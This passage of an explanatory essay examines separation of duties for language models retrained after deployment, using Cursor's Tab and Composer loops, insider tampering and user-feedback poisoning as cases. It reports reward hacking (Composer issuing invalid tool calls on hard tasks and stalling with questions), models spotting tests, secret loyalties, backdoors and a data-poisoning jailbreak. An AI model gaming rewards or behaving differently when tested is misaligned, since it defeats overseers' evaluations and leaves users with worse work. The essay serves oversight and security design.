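# Separation of duties for language models that keep training after deployment

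## What separation of duties requires, and how deployed models came to keep changing

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no single person can both carry it out and approve it. Banks and accounting departments use it to guard against fraud and careless error. Software companies use it when they require a second engineer to accept a change before it goes live. For a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, the sensitive task is changing the model that people are using. The usual way of building these models made the task easy to divide. One team trained a model, training stopped, testers examined the result, and then someone decided whether to release it. Some models now change too often for that sequence to work as it used to, and others may change without their users knowing.

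### Author, approver, operator

Suppose a company owes a supplier £40,000. A clerk enters the payment with the supplier's bank details. A manager checks it against the order and the delivery note, and approves it. A treasury employee then sends the money. The clerk is the author of the payment, the manager its approver, and the treasury employee its operator.

A clerk who could also approve payments could invent a supplier and pay herself. The operator needs limits too, because a treasury employee who could edit the account number after the manager signed could make the bank send a payment the manager never approved. So different people have to do these jobs, and what goes out has to be what the approver saw. The second condition is easy to meet with an invoice, which stays the same between the signature and the transfer. It is harder to meet with a model in constant retraining, because the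 model keeps changing after it is approved.

Computer scientists took up the idea in the 1970s under the name separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs a single key, because separate people or organisations can hold the keys, and one careless or dishonest keyholder can't open it alone. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, pointed out in 1973 that the principle also applies to computers.

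In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson applied the idea to commercial data processing. In their security model, nobody edits important records directly. People may only run procedures that someone has certified as keeping the records consistent, such as a payment procedure that always debits one account and credits another by the same amount. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. The certifier judges the procedure once, and it can then handle thousands of transactions without anyone judging each one. For a language model that retrains itself on a schedule, this is probably a more useful precedent than the two-key lock, since nobody could approve every adjustment by hand.

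*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains the current official wording on separation of duties in control AC-5. The control requires an organisation to identify and document which duties need separate people, then set access permissions on its systems to match. NIST leaves the choice of duties to the organisation, so a company can formally comply while separating the wrong ones.

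The discussion accompanying AC-5 is more specific. It gives the aim as reducing the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", so two people who conspire can still get around the control. Under this guidance, staff who administer access permissions should not also administer the audit functions, and organisations should consider all their systems together, because a violation can span several of them. For example, an engineer might hold one harmless-looking permission over training data and another over deployment. Only someone who sees both would notice that she can change a model and ship it.

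### Weights, and why freezing them matters

Applying separation of duties to a language model requires knowing what changes when the model changes. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, gives the standard picture. A neural network has a vast number of connected units, and each connection has a number, called its weight, that controls how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the network produces useful output. The weights determine how the model behaves, and a saved copy of them is called a checkpoint.

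Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. In post-training, developers then train it to answer questions and decline dangerous requests. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a rule called the reward function scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. When the scores come from people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

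Training sets a model's weights, so when a model is changed, the author is whoever chose the data, the reward function and the training settings. The approver has a harder job than a manager checking an invoice, or even an engineer reviewing a colleague's code. The engineer can read a code change line by line, but a change to a model may be a slight movement in billions of numbers, and the approver would learn almost nothing from reading them. The approver can instead run the model and watch how it behaves, but this takes time, and the model should stay unchanged until the review is finished.

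*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual life of a model as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. It points out that freezing is easy to overlook. Once the weights are fixed, a tester can ask the model the same question on different days and know that any difference in the answers is due to chance. Two teams can test it in different weeks and compare their results. Above all, users get the same model that the testers examined, so the findings hold until the next update.

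The freeze makes separation of duties possible but doesn't guarantee it. One person with enough access could still train, test and release a model. A separate tester who can report a problem but can't stop the release is only an adviser. In the Oxford essay's example, a government safety institute evaluates a model and writes a report. The release supposedly depends on that report, but the essay adds in an aside that the developer doesn't really care. Separation of duties requires someone else who can block the release, or at least a test the model must pass first.

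### Changes that leave the weights alone

Chatbot products can remember names and preferences without any change to the model's weights, though many users understandably believe from this that the chatbot is learning from them. Transformer reports that Claude's system stores information from chats in a separate database and looks it up when needed. Retrieval works in a similar way, with software fetching web pages or documents and adding them to the text that the model reads. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's first message, also adds to that text. Telling a deployed chat model that it did a good job has no effect on its weights.

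*Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) gives a compact way to distinguish these. A model is a probability distribution, P<sub>θ</sub>(d | c), where θ is the weights, c is the context (all the input the model receives) and d is the output. Memory, retrieval and system prompts change c, while training changes θ. One conversation can change both if a company saves it to memory for that user and later uses it as training data.

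The distinction matters most when something goes wrong. Someone can delete a stored document that causes harmful answers, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative writes that researchers don't know how to reliably remove a harmful pattern that training has worked into the weights. A company can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but then it also loses anything useful the model has learned since.

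Changes to the context can still be harmful. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe how tools and surrounding software can make a model more capable without changing its weights. Their example is Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. A company also needs approvals for prompts and tools, but these are text and ordinary code that a second person can read, so established software review methods suit them reasonably well.

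Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common technique that freezes a model's original weights and adds a small set of new, trainable ones, called an adapter. Transformer compares it to putting a sticky note in a cookbook. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adapt Gemini models in this way. The original file stays identical, but the model can behave differently. For separation of duties, an adapter has to count as a change of weights, because an approver who examined only the base model would have missed the newly trained weights.

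### Four ways the weights change

In the most familiar pattern, the named release, a company trains a new version, freezes it, evaluates it and puts it out under a new name or number. The leading chat models still appear to work this way. In June 2026 Goemans and colleagues called the current generation of language models "largely static". They cite a 2025 paper for this, so the evidence is somewhat older, but no developer of a major chat model appears to have announced a different practice since.

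The reason they give is that training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers limit the damage by mixing old material in with the new, which is easier to do in occasional large batches.

A named release can still learn from users, but only slowly. Grok 4.5, from July 2026, was trained jointly by SpaceXAI and Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool. The training material included trillions of tokens (word fragments) recording how developers and AI agents work with code. Outsiders therefore can't infer from heavy use of customers' data how often the deployed weights change.

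The second pattern is the silent update, in which the developer replaces the weights behind a product without telling its users. The developer may have frozen, tested and signed off on the new checkpoint, but customers can no longer rely on their own tests. A hospital that tested a chatbot in March and approved it for its staff may be running a different model by May, much as the manager's signed payment could go to a different account. Customers can identify their model from a dated version name, such as GPT-4-0613, but not from a product name alone.

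It is hard to establish how common continued training after deployment is in late 2026, because companies disclose little about how often they update their models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hedges even its basic claim that today's model is the same as yesterday's for this reason. The main chat products probably combine named releases with an unknown amount of unannounced updating.

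The third pattern, rolling checkpoints, shortens the freeze to hours. The clearest public case is Composer, Cursor's own coding model. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in March 2026 that they could turn users' reactions into an improved version as often as every five hours, running automated tests before each deployment. They had used the technique earlier on Tab, another Cursor model. Each checkpoint is fixed while it serves, but at the full pace there would be about 1,750 a year, too many for a review panel that needed one working day per version.

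It is unclear whether that loop still runs in December 2026, though a company has demonstrated rolling checkpoints on a real product with real users. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a revision of Cursor's documentation on 8 July 2026 removed Composer 2 and Composer 1.5, the model whose gains Jackson and colleagues reported, and added Grok 4.5. Cursor itself became Grok Build at the end of November. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, noted that the product keeps its agent harness, the software through which the model handles files and tools, but the harness is separate from the weights, so keeping it doesn't show how often the weights change.

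In the fourth pattern, which is still at the research stage, the weights change within a single session. Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, attaches a small memory module to a frozen core model, and the module updates its own weights when it receives surprising input. Nested Learning, published by Google in November 2025, arranges a network into fast layers that adapt immediately and slow layers that stay stable. Its test model, HOPE, has between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro, and the roboticist Chris Paxton told readers not to expect it to handle more than toy tasks yet.

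Such designs also blur the distinction between memory and weights, because the memory in Titans is made of weights and has no entries that a person could read. If a product worked this way, each user would soon have a slightly different model, and there would be no checkpoint to approve before use. An approver could only judge the rule by which the weights change, which is roughly what Clark and Wilson's certifier does. The cause of a failure would also be harder to find. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that with several learning systems running in parallel, "you don't really know who's making the mistakes".

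### How evaluations expire

The Oxford essay examines what happens to a model's approval once its weights start changing. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before launch, testers establish that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. The example then moves ahead six months.

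In that time CodeBot may have learned a lot about exploitation from legitimate discussions with security researchers, in which case the capability test would be out of date. It may also have become less likely to refuse requests. Users push back when CodeBot declines something, many of them security professionals or annoyed developers, and training on user satisfaction usually rewards giving in. Or CodeBot may have learned to behave more cautiously when prompts have the formal, systematic style of a test, in which case even a new evaluation would be misleading.

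No one in these stories means any harm, but someone who did, such as an insider trying to plant a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition to serve one person's interests), could hide the tampering among the same ongoing changes to the weights.

This is a thought experiment with no measurements behind it, and the three stories aren't equally convincing. The one in which refusals wear down needs the fewest assumptions, since it follows almost directly from rewarding user satisfaction. It is also more plausible because a model's refusal training is stored in the same weights as everything else, and nothing prevents later updates from changing it. The story in which the model learns to spot a test requires more things to go wrong.

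CodeBot is also a harder case than Composer, because nobody tests it between updates. Composer's five-hour cycle includes tests, so every checkpoint is evaluated, but only with tests that fit into five hours. Slower evaluations, such as experts probing for weeks to see whether a model would help with a biological weapon, can't be repeated at that pace. Their results go out of date as the model changes, and they tend to be the results that matter most.

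The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that continuous evaluation, the obvious remedy, could fail because a model that learns from all its interactions also learns from the tests, and may get better at passing them without getting any safer. A developer could prevent the model from learning directly from the tests by keeping test conversations out of the training data, but the model could still learn what tests look like in some other way.

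The essay puts forward four responses, and says plainly that none is fully developed.

- **Drift bounds** would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that passed evaluation, with an automatic re-evaluation if it strays too far. Everything depends on the measure. Two sets of weights can be numerically close and still differ on the one request that matters.
- **Update logging** would oblige developers to record in detail what a model learned after deployment. Logs help investigators afterwards. They refuse nothing at the time.
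- **Compartmentalisation** would split a model into stable parts that hold its safety behaviour and plastic parts that learn. Titans, with its frozen core, has something of this shape, but its designers were after better memory, and nobody has shown that safety behaviour would stay in the frozen part.
- **Continuous certification** would replace approval at one moment with constant monitoring, in which regulators see the model's behaviour in real time.

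The fourth proposal changes the approver's job most. A regulator watching a live model learns of a bad update after users have begun to receive it, so the regulator can no longer refuse the update in advance and can, at best, halt it. The Oxford essay expected that there would be time to solve this problem, judging in January 2026 that continual learning at scale was still fairly distant for frontier models. Two months later, Cursor published its five-hour cycle for Composer, a specialised coding model whose weights changed between checkpoints and not in mid-conversation. The forecast may therefore still hold for the large chat models.

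## How a language model is trained on its own users, step by step

An update loop repeatedly collects users' interactions with a model, turns them into rewards, adjusts the weights and deploys the updated model. Cursor has run such loops for two models, and its engineers have written enough about them for a reader to follow one cycle from a programmer's keystroke to a new checkpoint. Tab, the smaller model, predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Composer takes on whole tasks. A user describes a bug or a feature, and the model reads files, runs commands and edits code until it has finished.

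The Information reported in *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor* that SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. The engineers' accounts date from before then, and SpaceX now decides whether and how the loops run.

### Collecting reactions

Cursor runs its Tab model every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. That comes to over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. When the model shows a suggestion, the editor records whether the programmer accepts it. Cursor therefore gets its judgements from programmers during their ordinary work, while most developers of language models use fixed datasets or pay people to judge outputs.

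Composer's users don't give such a clear verdict. Software in the editor has to translate what they do next into a signal, which a data pipeline on Cursor's servers carries to the training program. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano described looking for signs that a user was happy or sad about a particular output, but he wouldn't discuss the reward signal when the host asked about it. Outsiders therefore know rather little about what the loop rewards, although they know a lot about how it works.

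One Composer cycle draws on billions of tokens, and feedback on an edit usually arrives within an hour. Under Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on a user's prompts, editor actions and code if the user turns off Privacy Mode. Users who turn it off may not be typical. For example, a bank's engineers are probably less likely to do so than hobbyists.

Such a setting works only if every later system applies it. The Information reported in *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* that engineers at Cursor discovered a potential problem in the weeks before SpaceX launched an AI agent, Grok Bot, in August 2026. The investigation shows that Cursor's staff thought confidential data might have reached SpaceX, but doesn't establish that any did.

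### Turning reactions into a reward

Tab's engineers wanted fewer bad suggestions. Sometimes nobody can predict what a programmer will do next, and it is best to suggest nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter to handle these cases. Parth Thakkar, an outside programmer, examined the filter in 2022. It computed a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score fell below 15%, Copilot showed nothing.

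Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back. In the simplified version of the reward that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero only when p is greater than 25%. A model trained to maximise the reward will therefore make a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is better than one in four, and otherwise show nothing.

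Now suppose an engineer changes the two values to 0.9 and −0.1. The expected reward becomes:

0.9p − 0.1(1 − p) = p − 0.1

The threshold has dropped to 10%. The expected reward for a suggestion with a 15% chance of acceptance has risen from −0.10 to +0.05, so training will now encourage it instead of suppressing it. In general, if the reward is *a* for acceptance and −*b* for rejection, the threshold is *b*/(*a* + *b*). Rewards of 3 and −1 would look like a much bigger edit but keep the threshold at the original 25%, so a reviewer has to do the arithmetic to know what a change to the reward function will do.

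Tab's real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more, so the effect of an edit would be harder to predict.

For separation of duties, Copilot's filter is much easier to supervise than Tab's design, because its 15% cutoff is a number in ordinary software that a second engineer can read, question and change back. Tab's 25% threshold is written only in the reward function, which is used during training. After training, the threshold is somewhere in the model's weights, where nobody can look it up. An engineer who edits the reward once influences every later checkpoint, and restoring the old values wouldn't immediately restore the old behaviour. Someone would have to train the model back or return to an earlier checkpoint.

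### Adjusting the weights

A method called the policy gradient turns rewards into new weights. The "policy" is the model, seen as a rule for choosing actions. The model acts with some randomness, so it tries different things in similar situations. For each action, the training program works out which small changes to the weights would have made that action more likely. It multiplies those changes by the reward the action earned, averages the results over many actions, and moves the weights in the resulting direction. This makes actions that earned a positive reward more likely and those that earned a negative one less likely, even if nobody knows why users accepted one suggestion and rejected another.

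The averaging only works properly if the actions came from the model being adjusted. Such data is called on-policy. For example, when the threshold changed from 25% to 10%, the old version of Tab had rarely shown suggestions with a 15% chance of acceptance, so its records contained few reactions to them. Developers have to give users the new version to find out how they respond to its suggestions.

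Cursor therefore needs to deploy each checkpoint quickly. Jackson and colleagues put the time between Tab's training steps at 1.5 to 2 hours, which covers releasing the new version and gathering users' reactions to it. That allows 12 to 16 steps a day. An eight-hour human review before each rollout would cut that to two or three steps a day.

If Cursor left the old checkpoint in service while reviewers examined the new one, all the data from that period would come from the old checkpoint. The company could use that data to improve the old checkpoint again, but the data would be off-policy for the new one. Jackson and colleagues expect off-policy training to make Composer's loop harder to run and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. An approval delay therefore does more harm here than in an ordinary software release, where a finished program can wait a week without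 getting worse.

Composer's live loop is already expensive to run. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that it is fully on-policy, so its processors sit idle for long periods. The loop also provides less information from each task than a simulation does. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the training program can compare the attempts. With a real user, the model gets only one attempt, which is part of the reason the loop needs such large batches of data.

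The pressure may ease, though. Cassano expects the cycle to get longer as agents take on longer jobs, because users who check on an agent only every few hours give feedback less often. If each round of feedback takes a day to arrive, a few hours of review will lengthen the cycle proportionally less.

### Testing and release

After Cursor adjusts Composer's weights, it runs the new checkpoint through its evaluation suites and deploys it if there are "no significant regressions". The whole cycle takes about five hours. The new checkpoint goes to people who use Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model, so they haven't chosen that version and may not have chosen Composer.

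The best-documented suite is CursorBench, whose tasks come from real coding sessions of Cursor's engineers, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The median task requires changing 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, and the instructions are shorter and vaguer, as real requests tend to be. Further tests measure whether the model copes with ambiguity and interruptions, follows instructions, writes good code, and leaves files unchanged when the user has only asked a question.

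These are sensible tests of a programming assistant, but a checkpoint could pass all of them and still have become more willing to write malware.

Cursor also writes the test for the model it trains. The technical report presented the use of in-house sessions as a way to keep test material out of the training data altogether. But in July 2026, Cursor disclosed in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an old snapshot of its codebase had accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data, giving the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor left the score out of the announcement, removed the data for future models and started a larger revision of the benchmark. The affected model wasn't Composer, but CursorBench is the only suite that Cursor names as a check on Composer's live updates, and a worse checkpoint could pass a contaminated test.

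The last step involves another company, Fireworks AI, which runs the servers on which Cursor's models produce their output during training. In Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor uploaded only the changes to the weights to a shared storage bucket after each training step. The changes came to a few gigabytes for a model with about a trillion weights, and Fireworks' servers in the United States and Europe rebuilt the full model from them. Cassano said the live loop uses the same technology for moving weights.

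The results were good by Cursor's measures. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. Cursor tested Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and they reflect user satisfaction, which can differ from the correctness of the code.

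### Two ways around the reward

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted. Jackson and colleagues report two cases from Composer's live training.

The first involved the tool calls Composer issues to read files and run commands. The pipeline originally threw away any example with an invalid call. Training made Composer less likely to repeat a failed attempt at a difficult task, but an invalid call had no effect because the example never reached the training program. Over many updates, the model came to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as failures, but they don't explain how they discovered the problem.

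The case is revealing because the fault was in a data filter. Discarding malformed records is routine, and a reviewer checking only the reward function might well have approved the filter.

In the second case, part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so a bad edit could lower the reward. Composer began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which carried no such risk, and the share of responses containing edits started to fall. The problem was less obvious than a broken tool call because a good assistant does sometimes ask what the user means. Cursor caught it through monitoring and changed the reward function.

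Changing the reward during training seems to be a normal part of the job. During Composer 2's simulated training, the engineers watched for odd habits and occasionally added rewards to correct them, such as when the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. They also built the training system to accept new code while it was running. Requiring a second signature for every change to the reward would therefore slow down repairs as well as tampering.

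### Would users notice?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every part of the product becomes a possible loophole. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas live users need working code and report attempted hacks as bugs.

This argument is fairly persuasive for failures that users notice. A broken tool call leaves the job undone, and a stream of needless questions is annoying. But in both cases, the only detection method Cursor names is its own monitoring. Hacks can also be caught in simulated training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes a model that was supposed to rebuild deleted features and instead recovered a missing function signature from a leftover cache file. In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside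 library's interface. Cursor found these hacks with automated monitoring agents, without needing customer complaints.

The argument also holds only if the reward captures what users truly want, a condition its authors state. Suppose a programmer asks Composer to get a failing test to pass, and the model hides the error instead of fixing its cause. The test passes, the programmer is pleased, and the edit stays in the codebase. This could look like a success on every measure in Cursor's A/B test, and a training loop that rewards those measures would teach the model to do it again. A chatbot can learn to flatter users in the same way, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update in April 2025.

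Other harms don't affect the reward at all, because the user may never learn that the code has a security flaw, or the person harmed may be a stranger whose data the finished program leaks. Rare behaviour is also hard to detect. Something that happens once in 100,000 sessions will barely move an average, especially in a loop that Jackson and colleagues describe as noisy. The loop wouldn't necessarily make these harms worse, but users' reactions wouldn't correct them. Cursor has published no measurements of either kind of harm in Composer's live training, so its claim about users is best read as applying to cheating that gets in their way.

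Real use has one clear advantage over simulation. Cassano said models can sometimes tell when they are in a simulation and try tricks there that they wouldn't use in production. As in the CodeBot example, a model's ability to detect simulation could also spoil the tests Cursor runs before each release. The company tries to limit this by running evaluations on a fixed copy of its production software.

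### Updating without a test, and learning without a reward

Two research systems from 2026 leave out parts of the loop that Cursor kept. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that trains a model while it is in use. The service stores conversations in a buffer, starts adjusting a LoRA adapter once it has at least 32 examples, and then loads the adapter into the running server. Each training step takes 5 to 10 seconds, and the published procedure does not evaluate the adjusted model before the next user reaches it. A developer can connect an existing agent by changing one line of code.

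The researchers tested it on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which had to follow a set of rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. An automatic grader supplied the rewards. Without training, the model followed the rules 27.2% of the time. Giving it notes on earlier attacks didn't help (24.1%), but the best training method raised the figure to 75.2%. So updating this fast can make a model more robust, at least when a program can reliably grade every answer.

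CLaaS also weakens the case for strictly on-policy data. It reuses old examples and corrects mathematically for their age. With one standard method, raising the maximum age of examples from one update to 25 increased the final success rate from 31.2% to 43.9%, but training collapsed when the maximum was 50. The best method, in which a copy of the model that has seen the grader's feedback acts as a teacher, still worked well at 50.

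Reviewers can't assume they have more than five days, the length of 25 of Composer's five-hour cycles. In CLaaS, 25 updates take only a few minutes of training, while Cassano says each of Composer's steps is very large. Nobody has published the equivalent experiment for a loop like Cursor's.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a model without a reward function. Users' machines send logs of the model's interactions to a server, where the model writes general lessons from them. The server then makes a frozen copy of the model with those lessons in its context, and trains the model to match the copy's answers without seeing the lessons. At the end of each round, the server sends the last checkpoint back for use, without choosing among candidate checkpoints.

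The tests were two simple text games whose rules the model had to discover. In Frozen Lake, where the player must cross a small grid without falling into a hole, one round raised a 1.7-billion-weight model's success rate from 7.3% to 31.1%. Most of the improvement came from the written lessons. In the other game, a box-pushing puzzle, a larger model's success rate rose from 7.5% to 21.4% with lessons, but only to 7.8% when it learned from the raw logs.

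Some of an approver's work would be easier here. Each set of lessons is text of at most 8,192 tokens, so a person could read it before training begins. The model also produces fresh answers on the server during training, so a pause before release would probably disrupt training less than in Cursor's loop. But the model itself draws the lessons from its experience, so it partly determines its own update. Players also get clear feedback in games when a move fails, and Dong and colleagues haven't tried the method on the messier logs of people at work.

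### Who can change each step

Cursor's publications describe its system but not its staff's permissions, so the roles in the table are partly inferred from the access each step requires. Author, approver and operator mean the same here as in the supplier payment example.

| Step in Cursor's loop | Who can change it | Duties that have merged |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentation in the editor | Product engineers; users, through their reactions and privacy settings | Customers help to author the next version by using the current one |
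| Data pipeline | Data engineers, who decide which examples to keep | Routine data cleaning can also change what the model learns, as with the broken tool calls |
| Reward function | Researchers who set and repair the rewards | One edit authors a whole series of checkpoints; the research team both writes the reward and looks for its failures |
| Weight update | Training engineers, through settings and code; the training program then runs on its own | Permission to run the program also authorises updates that nobody has examined one by one |
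| Evaluation suite | The team that writes the tests and sets the pass mark | Author and approver work for the same company, and may be the same team; a passing score can stand in for an approver's decision |
| Release | Deployment engineers; Fireworks, where it runs the servers; anyone who can replace the stored weights | Approver and operator, if a passing score leads straight to deployment |
| Live use | Users; staff who monitor behaviour | Operating the model also produces the training data for its successor |

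## What an insider, a user or an AI agent can change through the update loop

Composer's broken tool calls were an accident, and Cursor's engineers removed the cause once they found it. But an employee with a legitimate login, a user with an ordinary account, or an AI agent with permissions an engineer gave it for another job could use the same parts of the loop to change a model on purpose without telling anyone. None of them would need to break in. Separation of duties addresses this danger by ensuring that access to one step isn't enough to change the model everyone else receives.

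### Sabotage, subversion and secret loyalty

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), covers this kind of tampering. It defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise how an AI system behaves. It distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable or more expensive to run, from subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. Sabotage is fairly easy to notice because performance drops. A sabotaged Composer would do badly on CursorBench and probably never reach users.

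Subversion is harder to notice, but how much harder depends on its form. A political slant shows up in answer after answer, so testers who ask enough political questions will find it. A backdoor stays dormant until the model meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase or signs that it is working on government software, so testers who don't know the trigger will see a normal model. A model with a secret loyalty may have no trigger to find. It works out for itself when it can safely advance someone's interests, and hides that it is doing so. For example, a secretly loyal coding assistant could write excellent code for nearly everyone but leave weaknesses in the software of that person's rivals.

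Dave Banerjee, who co-wrote the report, defines secret loyalty more narrowly in an earlier essay, *Secretly Loyal AIs*. His definition excludes models that became misaligned by accident, models whose loyalty is visible, and models that merely drop their safeguards when they receive a password.

Backdoors are already feasible. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator got text into DeepSeek R1's training data through public code repositories, which gave users a way past the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne thought models at the time lacked the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation to scheme on someone's behalf, but might gain them soon. Models have become much more capable since, so that judgement provides little reassurance as of December 2026.

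### Insiders, and how a model gets promoted

Banerjee and Aarne consider hostile states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely ones, though the two groups overlap somewhat because states recruit insiders. They single out executives, who can often override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence the people reviewing them. A two-person rule that the chief executive can waive therefore fails to cover one of the people it most needs to cover. Junior researchers have less authority, but they handle the data, training code and weights every day, and their work attracts less attention than an executive's.

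The law may deter insiders less than expected. According to the report, prosecutors have not yet tested the main US computer-crime statute against an employee who subverts a model using access the company gave them.

According to Banerjee, the hard part for an insider is getting a disloyal model promoted to the version everyone uses. Training one could be easy, but a copy on one researcher's machine harms almost nobody. The insider would most likely have to persuade colleagues to adopt it because it also performs better. An approver who checks only whether a new version scores higher would be easy to persuade.

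An update in Composer's loop only has to pass the tests, so nobody has to be persuaded to adopt it. Switching to a new main model is expensive, which the essay describes as some protection because a company is unlikely to adopt one team's version without wide agreement. That may be true of a named release, which takes months of work and involves many departments. Composer's loop lacks this informal protection, and the company would need a formal one to replace it.

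### What changes when the release becomes a loop

An insider who wants to tamper with a one-off release has to do it before the model is frozen and get the altered model past whatever testing follows. If the attempt fails, the next chance may be months away, whereas with Composer's loop it could come within hours.

An insider can also split a large change into small ones. If a single release made a model refuse far fewer dangerous requests, testers would probably notice. Spread over fifty updates, the same shift might never be large enough to fail a test that compares each checkpoint only with the one before.

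An insider may not need to touch the weights or write any malicious data. Three other parts of Cursor's loop would do:

- **Data filters** decide which interactions the model learns from. The filter that threw away invalid tool calls taught Composer to make them, without anyone intending it. An engineer who did intend something similar could describe the change as routine cleaning.
- **Reward settings** can alter every later checkpoint through one edit, as the change to Tab's threshold showed.
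- **Test selection** determines what an approver gets to see. Someone who drops a test for insecure code, perhaps because it is slow or noisy, hasn't changed the model at all, but has made it easier for a worse one to pass.

Changing a filter, reward or test is an ordinary engineering decision with a plausible innocent reason, so a reviewer has to check how the change will affect the model as well as whether the code is correct. Different people should control the filters, the rewards and the tests, because someone who controls both a reward and the test for its side effects can change the test to hide them.

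The loop also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because the next update changes the weights again and may wear away tampering that would have stayed intact in a finished release.

### Users as unvetted contributors

Banerjee and Aarne say that poisoning post-training data generally requires inside access, because most of that data is private. In a footnote, they make an exception for a model that learns continually from its users. Users' feedback becomes part of its training data, so they could gradually shift its behaviour without entering the company's systems.

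Banerjee thought tampering with human feedback was unlikely, because doing all the rating oneself would take too much work and bribing anonymous paid raters would leave a trail. But that argument was about raters the company hires. In the same essay, Banerjee warns that continual learning makes a model more exposed, especially if it trains on input from regular users.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much one such user could do. The attacker in this test can write prompts and vote answers up or down, but can't write the answers or access the training system. The attacker therefore has to get the model to give a false or harmful answer some of the time, then upvote it. Training on those votes can make the model give that answer regularly, even when later users ask ordinary questions.

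The researchers simulated the votes instead of attacking a live product. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. One aim was to make the model treat an invented animal as real. When it had to choose between a true and a false statement about the animal, it chose the false one 65% of the time, up from 5% before the training. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a company that checked only general ability would have missed the attack's effect.

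The poisoning had less effect on open-ended answers. With training sets of up to 5,000 examples, the model mostly went back to what it had known before about the animal or the news. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of its open-ended answers contained the false claim. Another popular training method also produced much smaller effects, 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open-ended answers, although the paper calls the two methods' results comparable.

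Insecure code was the exception. The trained model used the insecure pattern in 60% of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer something it already knows how to do is easier than making it believe something new. This is worrying for a product like Composer, because its users' reactions wouldn't correct such a flaw.

The study doesn't show that one person could do this to Composer or ChatGPT. The models were small, one attacker supplied a tenth of the feedback in the main experiments, and commercial developers may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test. Still, the study gives companies good reason to treat every reaction as training data from someone they haven't vetted. Limiting how much training data each account can supply would help, although an attacker with many accounts could get around the limit. Security tests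 before each release would help catch insecure code, whoever caused it.

Users shouldn't approve updates either. Cursor judged Composer 1.5 partly by users' reactions. If a developer uses the same kinds of reaction to reward the model and then to judge whether an update succeeded, an organised group of users could influence both.

### Why a large amount of clean data may not help

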